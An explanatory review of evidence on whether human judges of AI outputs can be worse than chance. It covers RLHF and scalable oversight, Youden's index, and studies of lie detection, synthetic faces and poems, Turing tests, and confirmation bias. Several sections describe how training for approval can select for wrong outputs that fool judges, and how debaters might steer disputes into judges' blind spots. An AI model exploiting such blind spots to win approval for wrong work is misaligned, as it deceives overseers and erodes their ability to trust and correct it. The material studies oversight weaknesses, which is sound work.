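# When Human Judges Are Worse Than Random at Checking AI Outputs

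## What does it mean for a judge to be worse than random?

Most methods for training and supervising AI systems depend on a judge who can tell good outputs from bad ones. The judge is usually a person, but can also be a trusted AI model, and may compare two chatbot answers or decide whether to accept a piece of code. Developers use these verdicts as feedback for the system or to decide whether to accept an output. They usually assume that judges, though sometimes wrong, are right at least slightly more often than chance, so that combining enough verdicts gives the right answer. A judge is worse than random when they approve wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

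### Human verdicts as a training signal

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes the human judgements involved at every stage of making AI systems behave as people want. People curate the data, state the preferences from which models learn, audit the finished systems and monitor them in use.

The best-known of these uses is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect comparisons, in which people say which of several responses they prefer, and use these to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response by how much people would like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model replaces human judges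 in this last step because people could not read every response the language model generates. Lambert describes the score as at best a proxy for the real objective. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as code that comes with tests.

A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the human feedback used to train reward models "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous". Noise is a fairly benign defect because more data can make up for it. A more serious problem arises when judges cannot check the work at all. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Attempts to deal with this problem are called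 scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with human judges in which two copies of the same model each took three turns of at most 100 words, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Debate is attractive because each side has a reason to bring up whatever damages the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether such objections let a weaker judge mark a stronger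 model's answers more accurately, so that the marks can serve as rewards in training.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for a single answer. The experimenters normally tell the AI which answer to defend, and have it defend the correct one half the time (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*). In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. Carro and colleagues use consultancy to simulate the signal in RLHF, where the judge also hears only from the system under evaluation. The ordinary version is a somewhat harsh comparison because it forces the AI to argue for falsehoods that it might never have volunteered. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges are less accurate under ordinary consultancy than under debate.

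All of these methods end in a human verdict or a model's imitation of one. Whether they work depends on how that verdict relates to the truth, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of that.

### Chance, noise and errors that recur

Chance level is the expected accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two balanced options and 33% with three. A judge who picks the right answer out of three 40% of the time therefore does better than chance, even though most of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

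Judges make errors for several reasons, and the reasons matter more than the error rate. One reason is random noise, which is unrelated to the question. The judge skips a line, loses concentration or clicks the wrong button, and probably wouldn't make the same mistake on a second attempt. Repeating the judgment many times and taking the majority verdict corrects this kind of error. If a judge is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 verdicts about 98%.

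A systematic error recurs on the same kind of question. UK AISI lists several sources, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Someone who wrongly believes that a certain library function is safe will approve code that uses it every time, and so will every colleague who learned the same thing from the same manual. Asking again therefore repeats the error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI researchers, argues that an oversight method can overcome noise by sampling the judge often enough, but must use different questions where the judge is systematically wrong.

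Noise alone cannot make a judge worse than random. It only moves the judge's accuracy towards that of a coin flip, because errors unrelated to the truth don't favour wrong answers. A judge does worse than random only when their errors systematically favour wrong answers. Not all systematic errors have this effect. A code reviewer who always misses one rare type of bug may still be very good.

Response bias, the tendency to give the same verdict whatever the evidence, is a third source of trouble and produces most of the false alarms. A reviewer who approves everything is right 80% of the time in a batch where 80% of the outputs are correct, but only 30% of the time in a batch where 30% are correct, far below what a coin flip would score. The reviewer behaves the same way in both batches, and the verdicts contain no information about which outputs are correct.

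### Informedness

What is wanted, then, is a measure that ignores both the mix of outputs and the judge's general readiness to say yes. Informedness, written J, does this:

J = (share of correct outputs that the judge approves) − (share of wrong outputs that the judge approves)

A perfect judge approves all correct outputs and no wrong ones, so J is 1. The reviewer who approves everything has a J of 1 − 1 = 0 on any batch, and a judge who tosses a coin also has a J of 0. A negative J means the judge is more likely to approve a wrong output than a correct one. An anti-correlated judge is one with a negative J on some stated set of questions.

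C. S. Peirce published the formula for J in 1884, and W. J. Youden proposed it again in 1950 as a way to summarise medical tests, so it is often called Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the graders that score a model's answers during training, and calls a grader with J below zero "inverted" or "anti-informative". In the paper's mathematical model of a common training method, the sign of J determines whether the trained system gets better or worse, while noise that leaves J above zero mainly slows the improvement.

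J has a simple relation to accuracy in the experiments that people most often run. Write *t* for the share of correct outputs that the judge approves and *f* for the share of wrong outputs that the judge approves. The judge is right about a share *t* of the correct outputs and a share 1 − *f* of the wrong ones. If half the outputs are correct, overall accuracy is the average of these two shares, (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives *t* − *f*, so:

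J = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 50% then corresponds to J = 0, and 75% to J = +0.50. The same formula holds for an unbalanced set if the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs. It also holds when the judge must choose between one correct and one wrong answer shown side by side, because approving one means rejecting the other. The formula fails when the set is unbalanced and the judge leans towards one verdict, so calculating J then requires knowing the two shares separately.

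Figures from research on lie detection show why this matters. Suppose that judges call 61% of true statements true and 47% of lies false. Anyone who looks only at the lies will find that the judges do worse than a coin, and may conclude that people have the matter backwards. But if the judges call 47% of the lies false, they call the other 53% true. Treating "true" as approval:

J = 0.61 − 0.53 = +0.08

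These judges believe most of what they hear, which is a response bias, but they are slightly more likely to believe a truth than a lie, so their accuracy on a balanced set is 54%. A researcher who took the 47% as evidence of reversal and swapped every verdict would lower that accuracy to 46%.

A judge who is right about 30% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones approves 30% of what is correct and 70% of what is wrong, so J = 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. Swapping the verdicts produces a judge who is right 70% of the time about both kinds of output, with J = +0.40. In a sense, the original judge is more useful than the lie detectors, provided that somebody knows the verdicts are reversed, because they contain a good deal of information about the truth.

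High accuracy can mislead in the same way. A judge who always agrees with the AI scores 50% in ordinary consultancy, where the AI defends the correct answer half the time. In open consultancy, with an AI that picks the correct answer on 80% of questions, the same judge scores 80%. The judge contributes nothing in either setting, and J is zero in both.

### Where the reversal lies

In medical testing, a negative J usually means that the labels "positive" and "negative" were swapped, and swapping them back solves the problem. For judges of AI outputs, reversing the verdicts may also work, or it may do great damage, depending on which verdicts point the wrong way. There are three cases.

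*The judge is reversed on everything.* An annotator might misread the instructions and mark the worse response in each pair, or a program might store every preference in the wrong order. The judge at 30% on both kinds of output would be an example if the same figures held on every kind of question. The repair from medicine is right for this case. A modest number of questions with known answers would reveal the fault.

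*The judge is reversed on one kind of question.* The debate materials by Carro and colleagues show how this can happen. They cover ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and for each one they pair a true and a false general belief with true and false statements on ten narrower points. One false belief is that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Somebody who holds it will tend to think that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it constrained an existing market, and that an accident in 2000 involved a test flight, when it involved a commercial one. One false belief can therefore lead to several wrong verdicts from a person who may be sensible about everything else.

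An overall score can hide this kind of reversal. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, with equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs in both groups. Overall accuracy is 76% and J is +0.52, which most people would accept, but on the bad fifth J is −0.60. Reversing all of the verdicts would lower accuracy to 24%, while reversing only those on the bad fifth would raise it to 88%. The difficulty is knowing which questions are in that fifth. Because the same judge can be informative on one set of questions and reversed on another, the definition of an anti-correlated judge has to specify a set of questions.

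*The judge is reversed only on outputs selected to win approval.* This case is the hardest to foresee because the judge can have an excellent record. Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so that J = +0.60, and the wrong outputs it approves are all of one type, such as fluent derivations with a buried slip. Developers then train an AI system to win this judge's approval. Buried slips earn full reward, so they survive training, while clumsy mistakes earn nothing and disappear. If every remaining mistake is a buried slip, the judge approves all the wrong outputs. If it still approves 80% of correct outputs, J is now 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20.

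The judge in this example stays the same while the outputs change. Epidemiologists call a similar problem spectrum bias, where a test that does well at one clinic does badly at another with a different mix of patients. J turns negative only under the assumption that the judge approves the surviving mistakes more often than correct work. Training for approval may also teach the system to present its correct answers more persuasively, and if the judge comes to approve all of those as well as all the mistakes, J ends at zero. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes only the weaker claim that, for research tasks that are hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness", which describes a J near zero.

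*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raises the same concern about debate. It distinguishes the questions people ordinarily receive (the natural distribution) from those that reach the judge after the debaters have learned to play well (the induced distribution). A judge who errs on only 1% of natural questions could still err on most induced ones, because skilled debaters might steer nearly every dispute into that 1%.

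### Low scores that are not reversals

Luck, like response bias, can make a judge look reversed when they aren't. If a judge gets 45 out of 100 balanced questions right, the best estimate of their accuracy is 45%, which makes J −0.10. The standard error is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55/100, or about 5 percentage points, so the usual 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors to either side) runs from about 35% to 55%. That corresponds to a J between roughly −0.30 and +0.10, so the judge might be badly reversed, useless or mildly informative. Someone who guessed on every question would score 45 or lower about 18% of the time.

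With 450 right out of 1,000, the interval shrinks to between 42% and 48%, and luck is no longer a good explanation. The smaller the reversal a test has to detect, the more gold questions (questions with an independently known answer) it needs.

Researchers often test many judges and then remark on the lowest score, which makes the problem worse than the formula suggests. Among twenty judges who all guess, about one will score 41 or lower out of 100, and that judge will look reversed to anyone who doesn't know about the other nineteen. The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent. One hundred verdicts from ten people on the same ten questions are not a hundred independent tests, because one misleading question can lower everyone's score.

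*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides a real example of scores close to chance. In its benchmark, AI models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. Each model's confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points on either side of its score, and almost all of the models score within two standard deviations of chance. With 92 pairs, a model's score would have to fall to about 39% to be more than two standard deviations below 50%.

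TASTE also illustrates a different problem, which more data would not fix. Its "correct" answer for each pair is the one that experienced researchers preferred, and TASTE estimates that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Accuracy here means agreement with an opinion, though perhaps a well-informed one. A judge who scored far below 50% would have shown only that they disagree with the researchers. Calling that disagreement an error requires further reason to think the researchers are right. UK AISI's statement of the problem assumes that outputs have a quality somebody could in theory know, even if nobody can discern it now, so J is undefined for questions that have no such answer.

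When a question has a true answer but a judge can only be scored against other people's opinions, the score depends on the accuracy of both the judge and the reference. Suppose that each is as accurate on one kind of item as on the other, and that their errors are independent. If J₁ measures the judge against the truth and J₂ measures the reference against the truth, then the J computed from their agreement is J₁ × J₂. A negative product means that one of the two is worse than random, but it doesn't show which. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with a reference that is right 30% of the time on 42% of the items, and will look anti-correlated. Two judges who are each right only 30% of the time will agree on 58% of the items, which an experimenter who used one to grade the other would read as modest skill.

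## Are people worse than chance at spotting lies and machine-made content?

Calculating J requires items whose true status the experimenter knows and the judges don't. Psychologists have many such items from two kinds of experiment. In lie-detection experiments, the experimenters arrange for people to lie or tell the truth, so they know which statements are false. In experiments on machine-made content, they know which faces, poems or photographs came from a model. Both kinds of experiment have produced scores below 50%. The low scores for lies come from response bias, but for some machine-made content, people are more likely to call an item genuine if it came from a model.

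With either kind of material, approving an item means accepting it as genuine: calling a statement true, a photograph real or a poem human-written.

### Lie detection

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who watched or listened to strangers and decided, without training or equipment, who was lying. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute. Average accuracy was 54%. Where truths and lies could be scored separately, judges believed 61.3% of the truths and caught 47.6% of the lies. These are the judges in the earlier worked example, and the unrounded figures give a J of +0.09.

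Judges scored low on lies because of the bias towards belief already described. They called about 57% of all messages true, although in most studies only half were. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also disbelieved honest speakers more often (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo infer that studies differ mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could distinguish lies from truths.

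Timothy Levine built truth-default theory around this tendency, proposing that people passively presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. One consequence is that people judge truths more accurately than lies, which is called the veracity effect. Judges with Bond and DePaulo's averages would be right 60% of the time if 90% of the statements were true, and 49% of the time if only 10% were. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this effect, because nearly all of the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. Later work of this kind has changed how researchers interpret the 54% figure more than it has changed the figure.

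Bond and DePaulo describe a mistaken worldwide stereotype of the liar as someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact, which may also describe an honest person who is anxious to be believed. If such cues pointed strongly the wrong way, J would be negative. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether judges do badly because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars' behavior provides only weak ones, and found that weak cues were the main limit. Levine also regards the cues people use as mostly uninformative rather than reversed.

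An average could still hide settings in which people do worse than chance. Just under a quarter of the 292 groups with a percentage score did no better than 50%, and the worst scored 31%. Bond and DePaulo estimate that random variation in who the judges were explains a little under half of the differences between studies. Some of the rest could come from settings in which people really are slightly worse than chance. But in a study with 16 speakers, a few honest people who look shifty could also lower the score, because they would mislead every judge.

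### Faces and photographs

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested faces made by the image generator StyleGAN2. People could not distinguish them from real faces, which means J was about zero. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed the answers of 315 participants in that work and separated the faces by race. Participants accepted 51.3% of the real non-White faces as human and 50.5% of the synthetic ones, so J was +0.01. They accepted 52.2% of the real White faces and 69.5% of the synthetic ones, so J was −0.17. The overall result had hidden that people did worse than chance on White faces.

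Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White Americans. Each participant saw 50 real and 50 synthetic faces, one at a time, and judged whether each was human or computer-generated. They judged 51.1% of the real faces and 65.9% of the synthetic ones to be human (J = −0.15). A general tendency to answer "human" would not produce a negative J. Four of the five faces participants most often called human were synthetic, and four of the five they most often called synthetic were human. The result applies to images screened for obvious rendering faults, which would have given some of the synthetic faces away.

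The participants also didn't seem to know they were doing badly. Those who made more mistakes on synthetic faces were more confident in their judgments of them, so a developer who kept only the confident verdicts would probably keep the wrong ones.

*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports a larger failure with pictures made by ChatGPT. Participants recognised 62% of real images as real but only 20% of synthetic images as synthetic, which gives a J of 0.62 − 0.80 = −0.18. The 20% is 30 points below a coin flip, and response bias accounts for 21 of those points. Averaged over the two kinds of image, participants answered "real" 71% of the time, and someone giving that answer at random at the same rate would identify 29% of the synthetic images. The other 9 points are due to participants calling synthetic images "real" more often than they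 did real ones.

Photographs of other things produce low scores without a reversal. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people to judge the kinds of pictures that turn up in consumer disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. People caught 48.5% of the fakes from the most convincing of six image generators and accepted 64.2% of the real photographs, so J was +0.13. They were biased toward rejecting receipts. They rejected 51% of the real ones, which is slightly worse than chance, but they also rejected 71% of the fakes, so J was +0.20.

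The same experiment shows how little accuracy alone reveals. GPT-5.1, one of four AI models that judged the full set of pictures, was right 41.9% of the time. It never rejected a real photograph and caught 32% of the fakes, which gives a J of +0.32. Its accuracy was low because the set contained six fakes for every real photograph. The participants who saw ChatGPT's faces had almost the same accuracy, 41%, but a J of −0.18.

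Choosing the most realistic fakes doesn't always push people below chance either. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) generated several versions of each portrait with Midjourney and kept the most convincing one. His 165 users correctly identified 55.8% of the real pictures and 51.8% of the generated ones (J = +0.08). Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%, so some pictures misled most people even though the set as a whole did not.

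People may also be growing more suspicious. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum whose members decide together whether pictures and videos are real. In 285 cases with a known answer, the forum wrongly called 55 of 166 real items AI-generated and missed 24 of 119 AI-generated ones. This bias towards disbelief made real items increasingly likely to be misjudged over the year, but the forum still did better than chance overall (J = +0.47). These are collective verdicts reached after discussion, so they are weak evidence of how one member would do alone.

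### Poems, prose and conversation

Porter and Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people ten poems each in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. Five were by a well-known poet, and five were ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of that poet. The poets ranged from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. The researchers used the first five imitations the model produced, without picking the best. Participants were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements, so J was −0.07. The effect is small, but it remained when the analysis allowed for some poems being more misleading than others, so a few odd poems don't explain it.

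Most of the participants rarely read poetry. That matters because in a second experiment, with 696 people, readers rated the AI poems higher in overall quality than the human ones, but gave lower ratings to any poem they believed was AI-generated. A reader who enjoys a poem and assumes that machines write bad ones will conclude that a person wrote it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes that the imitations are any good in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He may be right, but the readers' reasoning is flawed either way because it depends only on what they liked.

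The largest reversal comes from conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one they thought was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, so they were right 27% of the time (J = −0.46). In the same task, they chose GPT-4o, included as a baseline, only 21% of the time (J = +0.58).

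News text gives a less certain result. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,438 judgements from 504 people on short news items, some written by people and others by seven language models. Participants identified 58.6% of the false AI-written items as machine-made, but only 44.6% of the truthful ones. The paper doesn't report how often they correctly identified human text, so J is unknown. People may do better on false AI text because they treat a dubious story as a sign of a machine, which would mislead them when AI text is truthful.

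Very small studies can show more extreme results. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, human accuracy was 19%, but raters could also answer that a text was a mixture of human and AI writing, so chance accuracy was not 50%. Raters labeled 5 of 30 human texts as human, compared with 10 of 30 fully AI-generated texts. The difference in rates is −0.17, and even if every rating was independent, its 95% interval runs from about −0.38 to +0.05, which includes zero.

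### How a cue comes to point the wrong way

For J to be negative, fakes must show more of the features people take as signs of genuineness than genuine items do. Realism alone cannot produce this result, because if a generator copied human work perfectly, people would accept fakes and genuine items equally often and J would be zero.

A simple model makes this exact. Suppose that people accept a face as real when it looks typical enough, that is, when its typicality exceeds some threshold *c*. Suppose also that typicality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of face, with mean *r* for real faces and *m* for machine-made ones. Then:

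J = Φ(*r* − *c*) − Φ(*m* − *c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Since Φ always rises with *x*, J is negative whenever *m* is greater than *r*, whatever the threshold. If *r* and *c* are both 0 and *m* is 0.4, people accept 50% of the real faces and 66% of the machine-made ones, close to what Miller and colleagues measured. Raising *c* to 1 makes people more suspicious and lowers these figures to 16% and 27%. They now reject most of the fakes, but J is still −0.12. Telling people to be more careful therefore changes their response bias, but they still accept fakes more often than real faces.

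Miller and colleagues attribute their result to StyleGAN2's training data, about 69% of which was photographs of White people. Models of this kind tend to exaggerate whatever is most common in their data, so the White faces it generated would look more average than real ones. In a second experiment, with 610 participants, the researchers examined attributes such as proportions, familiarity and memorability. People noticed attributes that did distinguish generated faces from real ones, but they took some of them as signs of the wrong kind of face. A machine-learning classifier given the same attributes separated the faces with high accuracy.

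*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found the opposite pattern with newer faces. It used racially diverse faces, and the fakes came from a diffusion model, a different kind of image generator. Participants called the real faces real more often than the synthetic ones and rated them as less distinctive, so treating typical faces as real would have helped. The paper also cites evidence that closeness to an average face does not reliably predict how real a synthetic face looks, so averageness is probably not the whole explanation for the earlier results. Whatever the full explanation, whether a cue helps or misleads depends on the source of the fakes and can change when the generator does.

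Readers seem to take their own enjoyment of a poem, and perhaps its rhyme, as a sign that a human wrote it. Every line rhymed in 89% of the AI poems but in only 40% of the human ones, and there was some evidence, though not firm, that readers associated rhyme with human authors. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the AI's persona instructed it to display what people expect of a human, while the real people only had to be themselves.

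### Which of these results are reversals

Below-chance accuracy is uncommon in the recent literature. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell AI-generated content from human work. Of the 34 accuracy estimates in those studies, eight were reliably above 50% and one was reliably below. If people had been guessing in all 34 comparisons, about one estimate would have been reliably below 50% by chance, so that result is weak evidence of a real reversal. People did best with voices, where all three estimates were above chance. This agrees with the conclusion in the title of *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*.

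However, the review is not well suited to finding reversals. Ramos calculates each margin of error from the number of people, ignoring how many items each person judged. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, 124 participants made about 12,000 judgements and were right 42.6% of the time. Ramos's method would give that result an interval from 34% to 51%, so it would count as indistinguishable from chance. The lowest figure in the review, 28%, is how often language instructors recognised machine translations as machine-made. Without the matching figure for human translations, it could reflect either a reversal or a habit of assuming that translators are human.

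The results that report both shares can be compared directly.

| Material | Genuine items accepted | Fakes accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truths and lies (Bond and DePaulo) | 61.3% | 52.5% | +0.09 |
| White StyleGAN2 faces (Miller and colleagues) | 51.1% | 65.9% | −0.15 |
| Midjourney portraits (Pavão) | 55.8% | 48.2% | +0.08 |
| Evidence photographs, hardest generator (Tan and colleagues) | 64.2% | 51.5% | +0.13 |
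| Reddit forum verdicts (Elmas) | 66.9% | 20.2% | +0.47 |

The results for the White StyleGAN2 faces, the ChatGPT faces, the poems and the conversations with GPT-4.5 are true reversals, although the one for poems is slight. The cue explanation has direct support for the StyleGAN2 faces and fairly good support for the poems, but for the ChatGPT faces and the conversations it is inferred from the negative J. The results for lie detection, the evidence photographs and the Reddit verdicts show some real ability combined with response bias, though the bias runs in different directions. The figures for truthful AI news and machine translation could reflect either a true reversal or response bias.

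All of the reversals concern where something came from, whereas a judge of AI outputs usually has to decide whether something is correct. Both people and machines can write true or false answers, and mistaking a machine's poem for a person's is not an error about its content. Loth and colleagues asked participants to judge both the origin and the truth of the same news items. Participants accepted 65.8% of the truthful AI-written items as true and 24.9% of the false ones, so J for truth was +0.41, even though they took most of the truthful items for human writing. Short news stories are fairly easy to judge, since readers can compare them with what they already know. A cue such as fluency could still mislead people about correctness, but only if it were stronger in wrong answers than in right ones, and experiments on origin do not measure that.

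## What do people do when the AI answer they are checking is wrong?

People who check an AI system's answers tend to know that the system is usually right. Several experiments have recreated this situation by giving people a mix of correct and wrong AI answers. In most of them, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers but an even larger share of the correct ones, so J was positive.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

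The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave people better conditions for checking than most experiments do. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers worded the questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting one into a search engine.

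The study used open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and moved the slider again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. The instructions described the AI's answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

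Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer, such as looking up the exact meaning of a Lojban word. The suggestions did not help, as participants who received them were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. Someone who accepted every AI answer without doing any research would have scored 75%. The suggestions failed partly because many were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

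The researchers also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, according to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers kept anyone from scoring higher, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

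The narrow spread among the others is more informative, because it implies that they largely got the same questions right and the same questions wrong, as they would if their errors were systematic. If each person had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Among participants who saw only the AI's answer, it was 4 points.

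These results don't show that the participants were worse than random. A judge whose overall accuracy is so close to the AI's cannot have a J much below zero. At 73% accuracy, the lowest possible J is about −0.03, for someone who catches none of the wrong answers and rejects about 3% of the correct ones. The participants probably did better than this, because they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

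### How research made people surer of wrong answers

Even when the AI's answer was wrong, participants were on average more confident in it after their research than they had been just after reading it. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

*Confirmation bias* relates this result to two well-known tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Here people took their initial belief from the AI's answer, and their later research mostly added support for it.

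The written explanations show that many participants made the mistake of becoming more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote of a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another, who had struggled to understand a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

Both lines of reasoning are partly sound. If people cannot tell which answers are wrong, accepting all of them is the best they can do with an AI that is right 75% of the time. Finding no contradiction is also some evidence that an answer is correct, but how much depends on how good the research was. Suppose research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a correct one. Out of 100 answers, 25 are wrong, and research exposes 5 of them. Of the remaining 95, 75 are correct, so confidence in those answers should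 rise only from 75% to 79%. If research exposed four wrong answers in five, confidence in the remaining answers should rise to 94%. Participants who were new to surgery or the law of evidence had little way of knowing how good their research was.

The same example shows why the rise in confidence is a sign of bias. A careful checker would become slightly more confident in the 20 wrong answers that passed the check and lose almost all confidence in the 5 that failed it. Average confidence in the wrong answers would therefore fall from 75% to about 63%, but in the experiment it rose. But the experiment had only twelve wrong answers, and online sources may have been misleading on some of them, in which case even a careful checker could have become more confident.

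The researchers are cautious about generalizing their results because they tested only simple forms of help on two-option questions, not debates with several turns. They think confirmation bias might be weaker with expert judges or questions that are easier to check. But they suggest that an AI's answer may bias judges even if they haven't seen it. For example, someone asked whether a powerful AI system is trustworthy can guess what the system would say, and may start out believing it.

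### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

In 2022, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported that people who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions better than the model or the people alone. It suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the transcripts and offers a less encouraging explanation.

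One of the two tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. People who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who sent no messages did best. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The reanalysis suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

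This strategy can score higher than the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 70% of the time on both groups. Each scores 70% alone. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they score 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%. They accept all of the model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so J is +0.40. But J is positive only because of the questions the person could have answered without the model. On the rest, they accept every answer, so J is zero. Once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, all of its errors will be on questions the person doesn't know, and J will be zero for the whole set.

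The number of messages is only indirect evidence for this explanation, because difficult questions might make people both talk for longer and answer wrongly, whatever their strategy. The explanation also doesn't work for the second test, QuALITY, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. Nobody could know the answers in advance, and the number of messages had no clear relationship to accuracy, but people with the model still did better than the model alone.

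### Below 50% on wrong answers with a positive J

Before the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, the researchers asked 192 people to question GPT-3.5 about similar material, which few of them knew much about. Each person answered four questions, one of which GPT-3.5 had got wrong in an earlier test. On that question, 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) were right. Overall accuracy was 71%, which implies about 82% accuracy on the questions the model had answered correctly.

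The 37.5% is well below a coin flip, but it covers only the wrong answers. On a two-choice question, anyone who accepts a wrong answer gets the question wrong, so:

J = (accuracy when the AI is right) + (accuracy when the AI is wrong) − 1

J is negative only when the two accuracies add up to less than 100%. Here they add up to about 120%, so J is about +0.20. This slightly overstates the participants' ability to check answers, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40 cases, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

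An earlier experiment, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), found a similar split. The researchers asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. The claims came from a game in which players try to write statements that fool other people. One group of 16 saw an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. People in this group were right 87% of the time when the explanation was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong. People with no help were right on 61% of the claims ChatGPT explained correctly and 49% of those it got wrong.

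Wrong explanations therefore made people worse at judging those claims than they would have been with no help. Even so, people accepted 87% of ChatGPT's correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a J of +0.22.

A judge with a positive J can still be less accurate than the AI. Out of every 100 claims, these people rejected about 10 correct verdicts and caught about 8 wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 74%, slightly below the 78% they would have scored by accepting everything. When an AI is right 78% of the time, a judge has to reject wrong answers at more than 3.5 times the rate of correct ones to do better than accepting everything (0.78/0.22 ≈ 3.5). If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19.

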